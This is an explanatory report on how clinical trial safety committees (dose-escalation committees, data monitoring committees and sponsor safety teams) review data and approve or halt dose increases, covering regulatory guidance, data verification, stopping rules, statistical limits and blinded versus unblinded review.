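# Safety Review Committees and the Authority to Halt Dose Escalation

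## Dose escalation and the committees that review it

A safety review committee examines the results of a clinical trial while it is still running and judges whether it can safely continue. The question is most pressing in a first-in-human trial, in which people take a new drug for the first time. Nobody yet knows what dose people can tolerate, so doctors start low, give rising doses to one small group after another, and review the results before each increase. Later trials, which may compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in thousands of patients, often have a different kind of committee that reviews the accumulating results every few months. Developers of the most capable AI models face a similar decision about whether to go on to a more powerful system, and some have appointed officers, committees or boards to make or review it.

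### How the dose rises

Researchers base the starting dose on laboratory and animal studies, which give a first estimate of what a drug will do in people. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), healthy volunteers should start below the dose expected to be pharmacologically active, unless there is a robust scientific case for starting higher. The protocol, the written plan of the trial, must also state the largest permitted step between two doses and the maximum number of cohorts (small groups whose members all get the same dose). It also sets a ceiling on exposure, the amount of drug that reaches the body.

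Suppose a protocol sets cohorts of eight, with six people on the drug and two on placebo. On the first day, one participant takes the drug and another takes the placebo, and the staff watch both before dosing anyone else, so that a violent reaction would harm one person rather than six. The agency expects this precaution, known as sentinel dosing, in every cohort unless the sponsor can justify leaving it out. If the first two stay well, the other six take their doses. The staff then follow everyone for a period fixed in the protocol, checking vital signs, electrocardiograms, laboratory values and drug levels in the blood. A new cohort may receive the next dose level only after a review of those results.

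The agency wants each review to cover all earlier cohorts as well as the latest one, because some harms appear late. A protocol might require 48 hours of safety data per person before a decision, but a serious event could occur on day seven. Sponsors also increasingly combine single doses, repeated doses and tests with food in one protocol, so reviewers may have to decide whether to start a new part of the trial as well as whether to raise the dose, often in little time.

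Participants in cancer trials are patients, and the dose may rise until side effects prevent further increases. The protocol defines in advance which side effects count as dose-limiting toxicities. The goal is often to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, a goal the agency considers inappropriate in healthy volunteers, who have nothing to gain from the drug.

### The parties to a trial

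The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial, funds it and is legally responsible for it. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the US definition, under which the sponsor "takes responsibility for and initiates" the investigation. Most sponsors of new drugs are pharmaceutical companies. The investigator is the doctor responsible for the trial and its participants at a particular site. In an emergency, the investigator can find out which treatment a participant received without asking the sponsor.

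Many sponsors hire a contract research organisation, a company that takes over some of the sponsor's duties, such as designing the protocol or checking the sites. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, judges before and during the trial whether the risks are reasonable. The regulator in the United States is the FDA. In the European Union, national authorities review trial applications and the European Medicines Agency writes the scientific guidelines. Regulators and ethics committees can both stop a trial, but they normally assess the escalation plan in advance rather than review the results of each cohort. A sponsor that wants to depart from the plan or exceed the exposure ceiling must submit a substantial amendment, a change that needs fresh approval. Within the plan, the people running the trial and whatever committee the protocol sets up decide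 how to proceed after each cohort.

### Three bodies that review safety data

Names vary from trial to trial, and "safety committee" can mean any of the bodies below.

| | Dose-escalation committee | Data monitoring committee (DMC) | Sponsor's internal safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it works | Early trials, after each cohort | Mostly larger, later trials, at planned intervals | Throughout, often across several trials of one drug |
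| Who sits on it | Sponsor's staff and investigators, sometimes an outsider or two | Outside clinicians and a statistician | Employees of the sponsor |
| What it sees | Results for each participant, often with treatment revealed | Safety and benefit compared between treatment groups | Reports of harm, with treatment revealed where necessary, but no results on benefit |
| What it does | Decides whether the dose may rise | Advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop | Advises the sponsor whether to report a risk |

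The dose-escalation committee is the least standardised of these. Kosov, Kloss and Bradley, who all work for the contract research organisation PSI, point out in *Beyond the IDMC* (2026) that it has no widely accepted definition. They propose defining it as a group of sponsor and investigator representatives, joined by independent members "as appropriate", that reviews safety data and guides escalation. They say a typical committee includes the sponsor's medical monitor (the doctor who follows safety across the trial) and investigators from the sites that have enrolled participants. A statistician may attend to advise but does not take part in the decision.

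Investigators are useful members of the committee because they have examined the participants. They also have an interest in the trial, and Kosov and colleagues accept that this may affect how they interpret the safety data. To address this, Kosov and colleagues suggest that the committee "ideally" include one or two outside members. The European Medicines Agency asks sponsors only to consider including independent experts, though it wants the protocol to record every member's role and relation to the sponsor. A committee made up entirely of people running the trial can therefore be consistent with the European guideline.

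Kosov and colleagues describe the committee's decisions as typically final and ready for immediate use, but elsewhere in the same article they call them recommendations. The wording probably matters less here than it would for a DMC, because when the sponsor's own doctor sits on the committee, the sponsor is already party to the decision.

These early trials have also become more important to drug approval. Between 2012 and 2023, trials that escalated a dose and then enlarged selected cohorts supported FDA approval for 46 uses of 36 targeted cancer drugs, according to a count that Kosov and colleagues cite. The FDA approved one of those drugs, avapritinib, based on results from 43 patients with a particular mutation. In such cases, a committee designed to make quick decisions about dose may be overseeing the trial that provides the main evidence for approval.

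A DMC is more independent of the trial. The sponsor sets it up, but its members should have no other role in the trial and no significant financial tie to the sponsor beyond their fee. They are generally the only overseers who see unblinded results (results by treatment received) on both safety and benefit. FDA wants them to have both because a rate of side effects that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that prevents deaths. After an interim review, the DMC usually recommends continuing as planned. If it recommends anything else, the sponsor still makes the final decision.

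FDA strongly recommends a DMC where participants risk death or serious illness. A DMC may be of little use in a short trial, because enrolment can finish before the committee meets. If a sponsor thinks a DMC is critical to a short trial, FDA suggests building in ways for it to act in time, such as a pause before each dose escalation. A DMC working this way does much the same job as a dose-escalation committee, but its members are outsiders.

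The sponsor's safety team has the narrower task of reading reports of harm as they arrive and advising whether the sponsor must tell the regulator and the investigators. For some reactions, a single case is enough to suggest that the drug was the cause. FDA's examples are agranulocytosis, a collapse in a type of white blood cell, and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. A single heart attack in a trial of older people does not show that the drug caused it, because some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. Someone has to compare the rate in those who took the drug with the rate in those who did not, and FDA would give that comparison to a DMC or another independent group. A team that sees unblinded safety data, whether in-house or at a contractor, should be separate from the staff conducting the trial.

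Reporting a risk to FDA also takes less evidence than stopping a trial, so a DMC may let a trial continue despite a suspicion strong enough to report.

### Where the committees came from

DMCs grew out of large, publicly funded trials in deadly diseases. FDA traces their first use to the early 1960s and the idea of a formal committee to 1967, when an outside advisory group submitted what is now known as the Greenberg Report to the US National Heart Institute. The group reasoned that someone had to monitor the accumulating results to keep participants safe, and that the people who designed and ran the trial could not be expected to do this with full objectivity. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial of cholesterol-lowering drugs in men who had survived a heart attack, was one of the first trials to use such a committee. Its committee compared the treatment groups while the trial ran, and the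 trial dropped three of its drug regimens early.

Pharmaceutical companies took up DMCs more widely in the 1990s. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, had asked since 1979 that every clinical trial include some provision for monitoring. NIH (1998) went further and required a board for trials at several sites whose treatments might put participants at risk. For a small first trial, it allowed the investigator to do the monitoring, reasoning that he or she might be one of very few people with any relevant knowledge of the drug. That is a fair point about expertise, but the Greenberg group had doubted the objectivity of such investigators.

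Two years later NIH's *Further Guidance on a Data and Safety Monitoring* (2000) closed part of the gap by requiring a written monitoring plan before an early trial began. NIH still considered an independent board unnecessary for many low-risk early trials, but thought one might be appropriate if a trial was blinded, ran at several sites or used a particularly dangerous treatment. It also explained why early and late trials need different reviewers. Close attention to individual patients may be the easiest way to detect toxicity in a small study, while a large one may require a statistical comparison of groups. Dose-escalation committees now read case histories while DMCs read tables, a division of labour that follows NIH's reasoning fairly closely.

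FDA issued its own guidance on DMCs in March 2006.

### The rules now in force

US regulations require a DMC in only one situation, emergency research in which some participants cannot give informed consent. Everything else in FDA's guidance is advice, and the agency says that "should" means recommended, not required. The February 2024 draft would replace the 2006 guidance, but in July 2026 FDA still listed it as a draft not in effect, so the 2006 version remained the agency's final guidance.

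Funders can require more than the law does. NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders and stroke, assigns each study a level of monitoring, ranging from monitoring by the investigator and the local ethics committee to monitoring by a full board. On 2 November 2026, NIH published a draft update to its 1998 monitoring policy, with comments due by 6 January 2027. According to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*, the draft would extend monitoring from clinical trials to all clinical research that NIH supports, in proportion to each study's risk.

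The European Medicines Agency's guideline on first-in-human trials, quoted above, revises a 2007 text and has applied since February 2018. It covers dose escalation more fully than the FDA draft, which is about DMCs.

The international standard for running trials is good clinical practice, or E6. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree common rules. ICH adopted the third revision, *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), in January 2025 and the current version on 16 June 2026. A second annex takes effect in the European Union on 15 January 2027, under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). *ICH E6R2 to ICH E6R3 Comparison* (2025), from ACRP, a professional association for clinical researchers, defines an independent data monitoring committee (DMC) as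 one that "may be established by the sponsor", so the committee is optional, as it is in most trials under US law.

### Approval to proceed and power to halt

In a trial that raises its dose in steps, nobody in the next cohort takes the drug until someone has approved the increase. Where the protocol gives that job to a committee, the European Medicines Agency requires the committee's conclusions in writing before the trial moves on. It also expects the planned data from the previous cohort to be complete. If the members cannot meet, or safety results are missing, the dose stays where it is. The agency allows a protocol to give reviewers more time when something unexpected turns up, but a sponsor that wants to shorten the review has to apply for a substantial amendment.

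Later trials usually work the other way round. Patients keep enrolling and taking the treatment while the DMC reviews its tables, and the trial continues if the committee misses a meeting or can't agree. A power to halt is the authority to stop work that would otherwise continue. The DMC generally can only recommend a halt, and the sponsor decides.

The difference is defensible. By the time of a large trial, earlier studies have shown that people can tolerate the dose, and stopping on a false alarm leaves the question unanswered after thousands of people have taken part. FDA warns that repeated looks at the data can suggest a harm that does not exist, just as they can suggest a false benefit, but it considers that stopping for harm usually requires less proof than stopping for benefit. In dose escalation, a pause may delay the trial by some weeks, while the next step exposes people to a higher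 dose than anyone in the trial has yet taken.

Most trials have some steps that need reviewers' approval and others that go ahead unless someone stops them. A dose-escalation protocol includes stopping rules that halt dosing at once when they are met. For healthy volunteers, the European Medicines Agency calls for dosing to stop after a single serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug. A large trial cannot begin until an ethics committee has approved it. At each decision point, it therefore helps to know whether the trial continues if the reviewers do nothing.

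The dose-escalation committee can hold up the next dose by withholding its consent, but its members often work for the sponsor or run the trial. The data monitoring committee (DMC) usually has outside members and a fuller comparison of results, but it has to persuade the sponsor to stop.

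## How a decision to raise the dose is made

In the cohort described earlier, six people receive the drug and two receive placebo. The decision about the next dose starts when the last of the eight completes the observation period set in the protocol. After a single dose in healthy volunteers, that period may be two or three days. For cancer trials, *Beyond the IDMC* (Kosov and colleagues) reports that it is typically 21 to 28 days after the last participant's dose. The sponsor and the investigators then have to collect the results, check them, meet, and record a decision before anyone takes a higher dose.

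Some of the most detailed published instructions for these steps come from the United Kingdom. Its medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs a voluntary accreditation scheme for units that run phase I trials, the earliest trials in people. Under the MHRA's *Phase I Accreditation Scheme Requirements* (2025), an accredited unit must keep a written procedure for dose escalation and independently assess the sponsor's escalation proposals. British hospitals have written local procedures that draw on the scheme.

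### The minimum data

The protocol has to define which participants count as evaluable, meaning they have completed every planned visit up to the time of the decision. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also wants a minimum number of evaluable participants wherever some may drop out. The review should still include participants who left after taking even one dose. Otherwise, it would leave out anyone who left because the drug made them ill.

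If a UK trial's protocol sets no minimum amount of data, MHRA assumes that the committee will review all the data from everyone in the cohort at every planned time point, as MHRA Inspectorate's *Dose Escalation* (2018) explains. A sponsor that wants to decide using data from fewer people or earlier time points must justify this in the protocol, where the regulator and the ethics committee can see it before they approve the trial.

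ABPI's *Guidelines for Phase I clinical trials* (2018), from the trade association of the British pharmaceutical industry, list the data the committee needs: adverse events (any medical problems after dosing, whatever their cause), physical examinations, heart monitoring, vital signs and laboratory tests. Where they apply, it also needs measurements of the drug in the blood and of its effects on the body. The investigator comments on all these data in an interim report.

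The minimum data should also be enough to show whether any stopping rule has been met. Suppose a rule halts escalation if a participant's liver enzymes triple within a week, but the protocol lets the committee meet after 48 hours. The committee could then approve a higher dose before a later blood test showed the rise. University Hospitals Bristol and Weston, an NHS hospital trust, includes this point in its checklist for investigators.

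### Checking the data against source records

Several people handle the data before they reach the committee. A nurse notes a participant's symptoms in the medical record, someone copies the note into an electronic form, and the sponsor's staff compile listings from the database. An event can go missing at any of these stages. A monitor, who checks a site's records, usually for the sponsor, compares the database with the original records to catch such losses. This is called source data verification.

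MHRA inspectors have found that some committees received incomplete data. Serious adverse events in the original records were missing from the committee's listings, nobody had graded some events for severity or cause, and some listings lacked important laboratory results and electrocardiograms. Some committees did not receive the drug-level data that their protocols called for. According to the MHRA Inspectorate, such faults either led to escalation when the protocol's criteria should have stopped it or created a significant risk of that.

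The inspectorate does not say how many trials were affected, and its statistics cover too few phase I inspections to estimate the number. MHRA's *GCP inspection metrics 2019 2020* cover 36 inspections, only four of them at phase I units. *MHRA's GCP Inspection Metrics*, a news summary of the agency's inspection results, reports one critical finding at phase I units, which concerned dose escalation.

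The inspectorate attributes part of the problem to electronic forms. When sites used paper, a monitor usually checked the forms before anyone typed them into the database. Sponsors now receive the data sooner, but often before anyone has verified them. Some sponsors' procedures still allow committees to use "dirty" data, a term that originally meant entries from paper forms that a monitor had already checked. Trials have also spread across more sites, so an investigator who once knew every participant in a trial may now know only a few and has to rely on the sponsor for information about the rest.

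UK bodies have responded by asking for complete checks. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees the ethical review of health research, expects sponsors to verify 100% of the source documents behind an escalation decision in a phase I trial, or to justify an alternative. *Management of Dose Escalation in Research Studies at UHBW* (Pavey, 2024) applies the 100% target to the critical data, meaning the data needed for the escalation decision. It also requires the sponsor to tell the investigator in writing what percentage it checked, both in Bristol and at other hospitals.

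*Framework for Conducting Highest Risk Phase I and Experimental Medicine Studies* (Faust, Edwards and colleagues, 2020), written for the UK network of clinical research facilities, acknowledges that full verification at every site may not be practical in every study. The inspectorate also accepts lighter checking in some trials, such as those where patients have exhausted conventional treatment and cannot wait. It wants the protocol to state that checking will be lighter, which lets the regulator object in advance.

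At the University of California San Francisco (UCSF), monitors from the cancer center's own data and safety monitoring committee must verify a cohort's records before the next cohort can open. Gawliu's *A Formal Dose Escalation/Safety Lead-In Request and Approval Process* describes the steps. The study team tells the monitor when the cohort's last participant starts treatment, so that the monitor can finish on time. The monitor confirms that participants gave consent, met the entry criteria and received the drug as planned, and looks for undocumented dose-limiting toxicities. The study team then sends a safety report to the committee's chair or vice chair, who either approves the next cohort or returns a list of things to fix.

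The UCSF checks found that 4.1% of participants were not evaluable and needed replacing. If such cases occur at random, a cohort of six has a 22% chance of including at least one. Gawliu does not compare these results with trials that used another method, so it is hard to say how much harm the checks prevented. Approval took about two business days after the request. This excludes the checking done beforehand, but it suggests that a sponsor can verify every cohort without delaying the trial much.

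### Drug levels in the blood

A dose that causes no worrying symptoms may still be close to a dangerous one. Laboratory staff therefore measure how much drug reached each participant's blood, and the committee compares the results with the exposure ceiling in the protocol. The EMA tells reviewers to use the highest exposure in any individual rather than the average. If the ceiling is 100 units and five people reach 70 while one reaches 110, the cohort has exceeded the ceiling even though the average is about 77.

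Drug levels also help the committee predict the effect of the next step. If the last doubling of the dose tripled the exposure, another doubling could triple it again or raise it even more, and EMA advises considering smaller steps. According to ABPI, doses often rise three- to fivefold at each step early in a trial, with smaller increases around the expected treatment range. At those early steps, a wrong assumption about exposure can give a cohort far more exposure than intended.

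ABPI expects the measurements to be ready before the next dose, but allows exceptions, for example after the first dose. The sponsor and the investigator must agree on any exception beforehand and justify it in the protocol. EMA likewise accepts a reduced set of drug-level data in some cases.

### The meeting and the signed record

Kosov and colleagues recommend in *Beyond the IDMC* that the committee meet by teleconference, ideally within 72 hours of the data becoming available. A coordinator sends each member a package with a narrative for every participant and charts of laboratory values over time. If the cohort has only three people, the members discuss each participant separately. Members know who received placebo in some trials but not in others. When a dose-limiting toxicity occurs before the cohort is complete, the committee may meet early to decide whether to add participants or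 suspend escalation.

The committee needs a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid decision. Pavey requires sponsors to define in advance the quorum and who must attend, and requires the investigator to keep evidence of who was there. She lets sponsors set the number for each trial.

The model terms of reference by Faust and colleagues require five members to take part, but they apply to a different body, the early phase safety committee, which a hospital sets up to decide whether to host a risky study. The five must include a pharmacologist or someone similarly qualified, the research facility's director or associate director, and a manager responsible for governance or quality. Nobody involved in the study may assess it. The committee signs off the risk assessment before the trial starts and reviews later protocol changes.

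For the highest-risk studies, Faust and colleagues also want a local safety process to review the full escalation package. If the local investigator is less experienced, the hospital committee oversees the escalation on site and documents that it complies with good clinical practice. The framework includes a decision tree for this.

Neither Kosov and colleagues nor Pavey prescribes a majority for the vote, so a trial that needs one must set it in its charter. British guidance relies more on separate approvals. Under the 2015 version of MHRA's *Phase I Accreditation Scheme Guidance Document*, both the sponsor and the site's principal investigator should approve an increase, and if several sites are recruiting, all their investigators should be involved. At UHBW, the investigator must also authorise the increase in writing before it takes effect there. An unconvinced investigator can therefore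 withhold the new dose from local participants even if the rest of the committee favours it.

The investigator has to see the data to use that power well. Pavey accepts attendance at the meeting, a copy of the data package, sufficiently detailed minutes or a written summary. Minutes and summaries are weaker safeguards, because the investigator cannot spot an event that the writer left out. According to Faust and colleagues, full MHRA accreditation requires investigators to review the whole dataset. In 2018 the MHRA Inspectorate warned that an investigator who had not made sure the data were accurate could lose the defence of due diligence and face prosecution if inaccurate data led to a participant being harmed.

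After the meeting, the written outcome is circulated. The UHBW investigator completes an authorisation checklist and sends it to the pharmacy, the staff who will give the drug and the sponsor. Informing the pharmacy matters most, since a pharmacist working from an old instruction could prepare the wrong dose. Under University Hospitals of Leicester's *Set Up and Management of Phase I Trials* (2026), the investigator passes on the outcome of dose review meetings to key staff. The investigator or a delegate also completes a dosing-day checklist before any patient takes the drug.

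The MHRA wants the decision recorded before anyone else receives a dose. Its inspectors look for the minutes, the agreed decision, proof that someone verified the data and gave them to the committee, and evidence that the relevant staff received the decision. These records let an inspector reconstruct the decision years later. The MHRA expects the same records when a committee keeps the dose the same or lowers it.

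### The possible outcomes

The committee has more choices than yes or no. The protocol determines which of them it can use without a substantial amendment.

| Outcome | What happens next | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | A new cohort takes the next planned dose | The data are complete and no stopping rule applies |
| Repeat | Another cohort takes the same dose | Not acceptable to EMA if that dose has met a stopping rule for escalation |
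| Choose an intermediate dose | A new cohort takes a dose between two planned levels | The protocol must provide for it, or the sponsor needs an amendment |
| Enlarge the cohort | More people take the current dose | Useful when one toxicity has left the result unclear |
| Lower | The next participants take a smaller dose | May follow a toxicity or an unexpectedly high drug level |
| Pause | Dosing waits while the committee obtains more information | Restart is possible within conditions set in the protocol |
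| Stop | Escalation ends, or the whole trial does | The protocol should say which, and whether the stop is final |

Stopping rules can remove some of these choices. For healthy volunteers, the EMA calls for a halt after one serious reaction, or after severe reactions in two people in the same cohort. A reaction is "serious" if it has consequences such as a hospital stay or a threat to life, while "severe" describes its intensity. Severe headaches in two people in a cohort could therefore halt dosing even if neither person needed hospital treatment.

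After such a halt, the committee can resume the trial without an amendment only if it finds that the case fully meets conditions set in advance in the protocol. Otherwise, the sponsor must submit an amendment that explains the proposed dose and why the trial should continue.

### What a clean cohort proves

If none of the six people on the drug has a serious problem, the committee has some reassurance, but it can't rule out even a fairly common harm. If a harm affects 10% of people, each participant has a 90% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that all six avoid it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

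The same calculation can be reversed to find the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with a clean result. Statisticians usually reject a rate if a clean cohort would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate. With six participants, solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives a limit of about 39%, called the one-sided 95% upper bound, so zero events in six people does not rule out a drug that harms more than a third of those who take it.

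The two people on placebo do not lower the bound, because they did not take the drug. Losing participants who took it raises the bound to 45% with five evaluable people and 63% with three. To bring it down to 10%, the trial would need 29 people at the same dose with no events.

Small cohorts are still useful because the committee has more evidence than the yes-or-no count behind the bound. It also has animal data, blood levels, laboratory trends and the results at lower doses. A drug that harms a third of people at one dose will often have caused milder symptoms at the dose before. Much of the committee's confidence comes from these other signs, so an incomplete listing weakens the decision more than the count alone would suggest. Small cohorts are weakest at detecting a rare harm that gives no warning. If a reaction affects one person in a hundred, there is a 94% chance that none of the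 six people in a cohort will have it.

### How a statistical model limits the committee

Some cancer trials use a model to set a dose limit from the number of toxicities. A typical rule bars a dose if there is more than a 25% chance that its true toxicity rate exceeds 33%. The committee needs a starting assumption, called a prior, about how likely each possible rate is. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The model then updates these probabilities with the results from each cohort.

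If six people have been treated with no toxicities, the chance that the true toxicity rate exceeds 33% is 0.67⁷, or about 6%. Each toxicity raises that chance sharply.

| Toxicities among six treated | Chance that the true rate exceeds 33% | Result under a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | Dose permitted |
| 1 | 27% | Dose barred |
| 2 | 58% | Dose barred |

One toxicity in six people is an observed rate of 17%, half the threshold, but the rule bars the dose because six people are too few to rule out a much higher rate. The traditional "3 + 3" design allows an increase after the same result. In that design, three people take a dose, and if one has a dose-limiting toxicity, three more take it. If nobody else is affected, the dose goes up. A dose with a true toxicity rate of 50% would pass this test about 17% of the time.

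Real models do not treat each dose in isolation. Daniells, Jaki and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design*, developed one for a cancer drug given alone or alongside a second drug. For the drug on its own, the model is

logit(p) = α₀ + α₁ log(d/D*),

where p is the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity at dose d, D* is a fixed reference dose, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The two α values describe a single curve covering all the doses, and the model assumes that toxicity rises with dose. A result at one dose therefore changes the estimates at all the others. A third term adds risk when patients take the second drug as well.

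Daniells and colleagues show the effect in two hypothetical trials, both starting at 80 mg. In one, the first cohort had no toxicities, and the model recommended 160 mg. A separate rule against skipping doses excluded anything higher. In the other, the first cohort had three toxicities, so only 20 mg was allowed, although nobody had yet taken 20 mg or 40 mg. When the next cohort tolerated 20 mg, the model allowed 40 mg. Across the team's computer simulations, the model selected overly toxic doses less than half as often as two alternative designs, and was similarly accurate in finding a suitable dose. They note that few real trials use such models.

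The choice of limit settles some of the committee's decisions before it first meets. Daniells and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 25% limit had good safety properties. They tested limits from 25% to 45%, because a stricter limit can also stop a trial from finding the right dose. They chose 40%, with a toxicity threshold of 30% rather than 33%. Under the uniform prior used above, one toxicity in six patients gives a 33% chance that the true toxicity rate exceeds 30%, so a 25% limit would bar the dose but a 40% limit would permit it.

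The committee chooses the dose within the limit set by the model. It can usually pick a dose below that limit, for instance because of a worrying trend that does not count as a dose-limiting toxicity, but it usually cannot pick one above it.

### Fixed rules and judgement

Sponsors write escalation rules before anyone knows how the trial will go, and a committee meeting months later is under more pressure. MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* (2026), guidance in force since 28 April 2026, warns that people working on a trial may put speed or financial milestones ahead of quality. It also says sponsors should identify early what is critical to a trial's quality, and its examples include decisions on dose escalation and stopping. When several committee members work for the sponsor, a rule they cannot relax is valuable protection, and an inspector can check afterwards whether they followed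 it.

Even a fixed rule depends on judgement. EMA's stopping rule counts a serious event only if the drug is at least possibly responsible, and a doctor has to decide that. If the doctor blames a volunteer's collapse on a blood test, the rule does not apply. The inspectors also found events that nobody had graded for severity or cause, which is troubling because a committee cannot apply the rule to them.

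Rules also miss patterns that nobody thought of in advance, and no protocol can cover every combination of reactions. For example, three of the six people on the drug might feel moderately dizzy just as its level in their blood peaks. If nobody has had a serious or severe reaction, EMA's basic stopping rules would allow the next dose, but a sensible doctor might want a smaller increase. EMA suggests that sponsors consider criteria for moderate reactions, taking into account how many people have them, whether they coincide with the drug's effects and what similar drugs have done.

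ABPI recommends flexible wording on dose escalation because an overly rigid protocol requires an amendment for every surprise. In 2018 MHRA aimed to assess amendments to phase I trials within 14 days and had no formal fast track. ABPI also wants the protocol to state the limits within which the committee can decide. These limits are essential because wording loose enough to permit a smaller dose step might otherwise permit a larger one.

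The best arrangement is probably to fix an upper limit and let the committee use its judgement below it, as in trials that use a model. However, a committee that keeps choosing small steps will give more people doses too low to help them, which matters to cancer patients with little time left. The trial may also run out of participants before it reaches a useful dose. But the committee can correct an overcautious step at its next meeting, whereas it may not be able to undo the harm from an overdose.

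## What blinded and unblinded data show a committee

In the earlier example of three dizzy people in a cohort of eight, all three had taken the drug. If two of them had taken the placebo, the committee might have suspected the fasting or the blood tests instead. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who examine them know who took what, because that knowledge could change how people describe their symptoms and how doctors record them. Sponsors decide separately whether the committee should know, and their decisions differ.

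### Four levels of access

The table shows what a committee would learn at each level if all three dizzy people had taken the drug.

| Level of access | What the committee learns |
|---|---|
| Pooled blinded data | Three of eight people felt dizzy |
| Coded groups | Three of six in group A felt dizzy, and neither of the two in group B |
| Unblinded group totals | Three of six on the drug felt dizzy, and neither of the two on placebo |
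| Each participant's treatment | Which three people they were, how much drug reached their blood and when the dizziness began |

Coding the groups as A and B conceals very little in this cohort. One group has six people and the other has two, so anyone who has read the protocol can tell from the sizes which group took the drug. In a large trial with equal groups, members can see from coded data that one group is doing worse, but not whether it is the group on the drug.

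Pooled data can reveal more than the sponsor intends. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), the agency's final guidance on DMCs, warns that even pooled results may be informative. Suppose a trial has two equal groups, researchers expect 10% of placebo patients to die, and 15% of all patients have died. A reader could infer that the death rate on the drug may be about 20%. But that estimate depends on the 10% assumption, and if fewer placebo patients die than expected, the pooled rate could hide a serious harm from the drug.

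Pooling also understates drug levels. If the six people on the drug average 80 units and the two on placebo have none, the cohort's average is 60. Showing each person's level would correct this but also reveal who took the placebo.

A DMC mostly reads group totals, but FDA suggests that it may also need the details of every death, or of events that the drug probably caused, such as acute liver failure.

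### What unblinding adds in a cohort of eight

If the drug is harmless and two of the eight people fall ill by chance, both will be on the drug 54% of the time, because 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two people on the drug. One will be on the drug and the other on placebo 43% of the time (12 pairs), and both will be on placebo 4% of the time (one pair).

A committee that finds that both ill people took the drug has learned very little, because that is also the most likely result with a harmless drug. Even for the theory that the drug causes every such illness, the finding multiplies the odds by only 28/15, or a little under two. Finding that even one of the ill people took placebo would be more useful, because it would rule that theory out.

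| People ill out of eight | Chance that all of them took the drug, if it is harmless |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 21% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 6 | 4% |

If six of the eight people fall ill, there are again 28 possible groups, and only one consists of exactly the six on the drug. If unblinding shows that this is the group that fell ill, the odds that the drug is the cause rise by a factor of up to 28. A shared cause such as contaminated food also becomes unlikely, because the two people on placebo ate the same meals and stayed well. In the 2006 London trial of TGN1412, all six people on the drug fell ill and neither person on placebo did.

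A blinded committee would not have to wait for the codes in such a case. Only two people took the placebo, so at least four of the six who are ill must have taken the drug, which is reason enough to halt. Unblinding is more useful in less obvious, intermediate cases and when the committee can pool several cohorts.

*A phase I, randomized, observer-blinded, single and multiple ascending-dose study* (Staton, Peng and colleagues, 2019) tested BITS7201A, an antibody that Genentech was developing for asthma. Across five single-dose cohorts, 12 of 31 people on the drug (39%) and five of ten on placebo (50%) had at least one adverse event. A reader who saw only pooled data would know that 17 of 41 people had adverse events, and might blame the drug for many of them. Because the comparison combines five doses, it is weaker evidence about the highest dose than about the drug in general.

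### Three early trials

*Low-dose interleukin-2 in patients with stable ischaemic heart disease* (Zhao, Kostapanos and colleagues, 2018) sets out the protocol for LILACS, a trial of the immune drug aldesleukin in heart patients. Each cohort has three patients on the drug and two on placebo in the first part of the trial, and six on the drug and two on placebo in the second. A trial management group, made up mostly of people running the trial, chooses each new dose. The group's statistician knows which treatment each patient received but shows the other members only pooled results.

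The protocol also provides for an independent DMC, which sees unblinded data between the two parts and whenever a stopping rule halts dosing. Dosing halts if two patients in the same cohort have serious or severe reactions that may be due to the drug. If two patients in a cohort of five fell ill, both would be on placebo one time in ten by chance, so some halts will be false alarms, which the DMC can identify. But a run of milder reactions among the patients on the drug might never reach the DMC, and the management group could raise the dose without noticing the pattern.

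The arrangement is also awkward for the statistician, who may know that every ill patient took the drug but must keep quiet while colleagues discuss the next dose.

Zhao and colleagues describe blinded review as the commercial standard for trials of this kind, but Genentech used unblinded review for BITS7201A. Its safety monitoring committee, made up of the medical monitor and representatives from biostatistics and drug safety, knew the treatment assignments and decided on each dose increase. The participants and the site staff, apart from a pharmacist, did not know the assignments. The protocol counted an adverse event as dose-limiting only if the person had received the drug, so applying that rule required knowing the assignments. The committee could apply it directly, but its members held jobs that sponsors usually fill with their own staff.

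*A phase 1, single-center, randomized, dose finding study* (Almansour-Alzamil, 2026) is the protocol for a trial of a DNA vaccine against COVID-19, in which 42 healthy adults receive one of three doses or a placebo. An independent statistician gives unblinded safety data to the data monitoring committee (DMC), which decides whether the next cohort may take a higher dose. The sponsor and the investigators remain blinded.

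| | LILACS | BITS7201A | COVID-19 DNA vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the next dose | Trial management group | Medical monitor, biostatistics and drug safety | DMC |
| What they see | Pooled results, except for the statistician | Treatment assignments | Unblinded safety data |
| Who remains blinded | The rest of the management group and the participants | Participants and most site staff | Sponsor, investigators, participants and most site staff |

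The vaccine protocol's stopping rules have a flaw. Most of them count only events in people who received the vaccine. For example, vaccination stops after one possibly related grade 4 (potentially life-threatening) event or two grade 3 (severe) events. But the protocol asks the investigator and the sponsor to watch for these events, and neither knows who received the vaccine. They could cautiously treat everyone as vaccinated until the DMC tells them otherwise. If they leave the count to the DMC, safety depends on how fast reports reach it. The investigator has 24 hours to tell the sponsor about a serious event, and the sponsor then tells the DMC.

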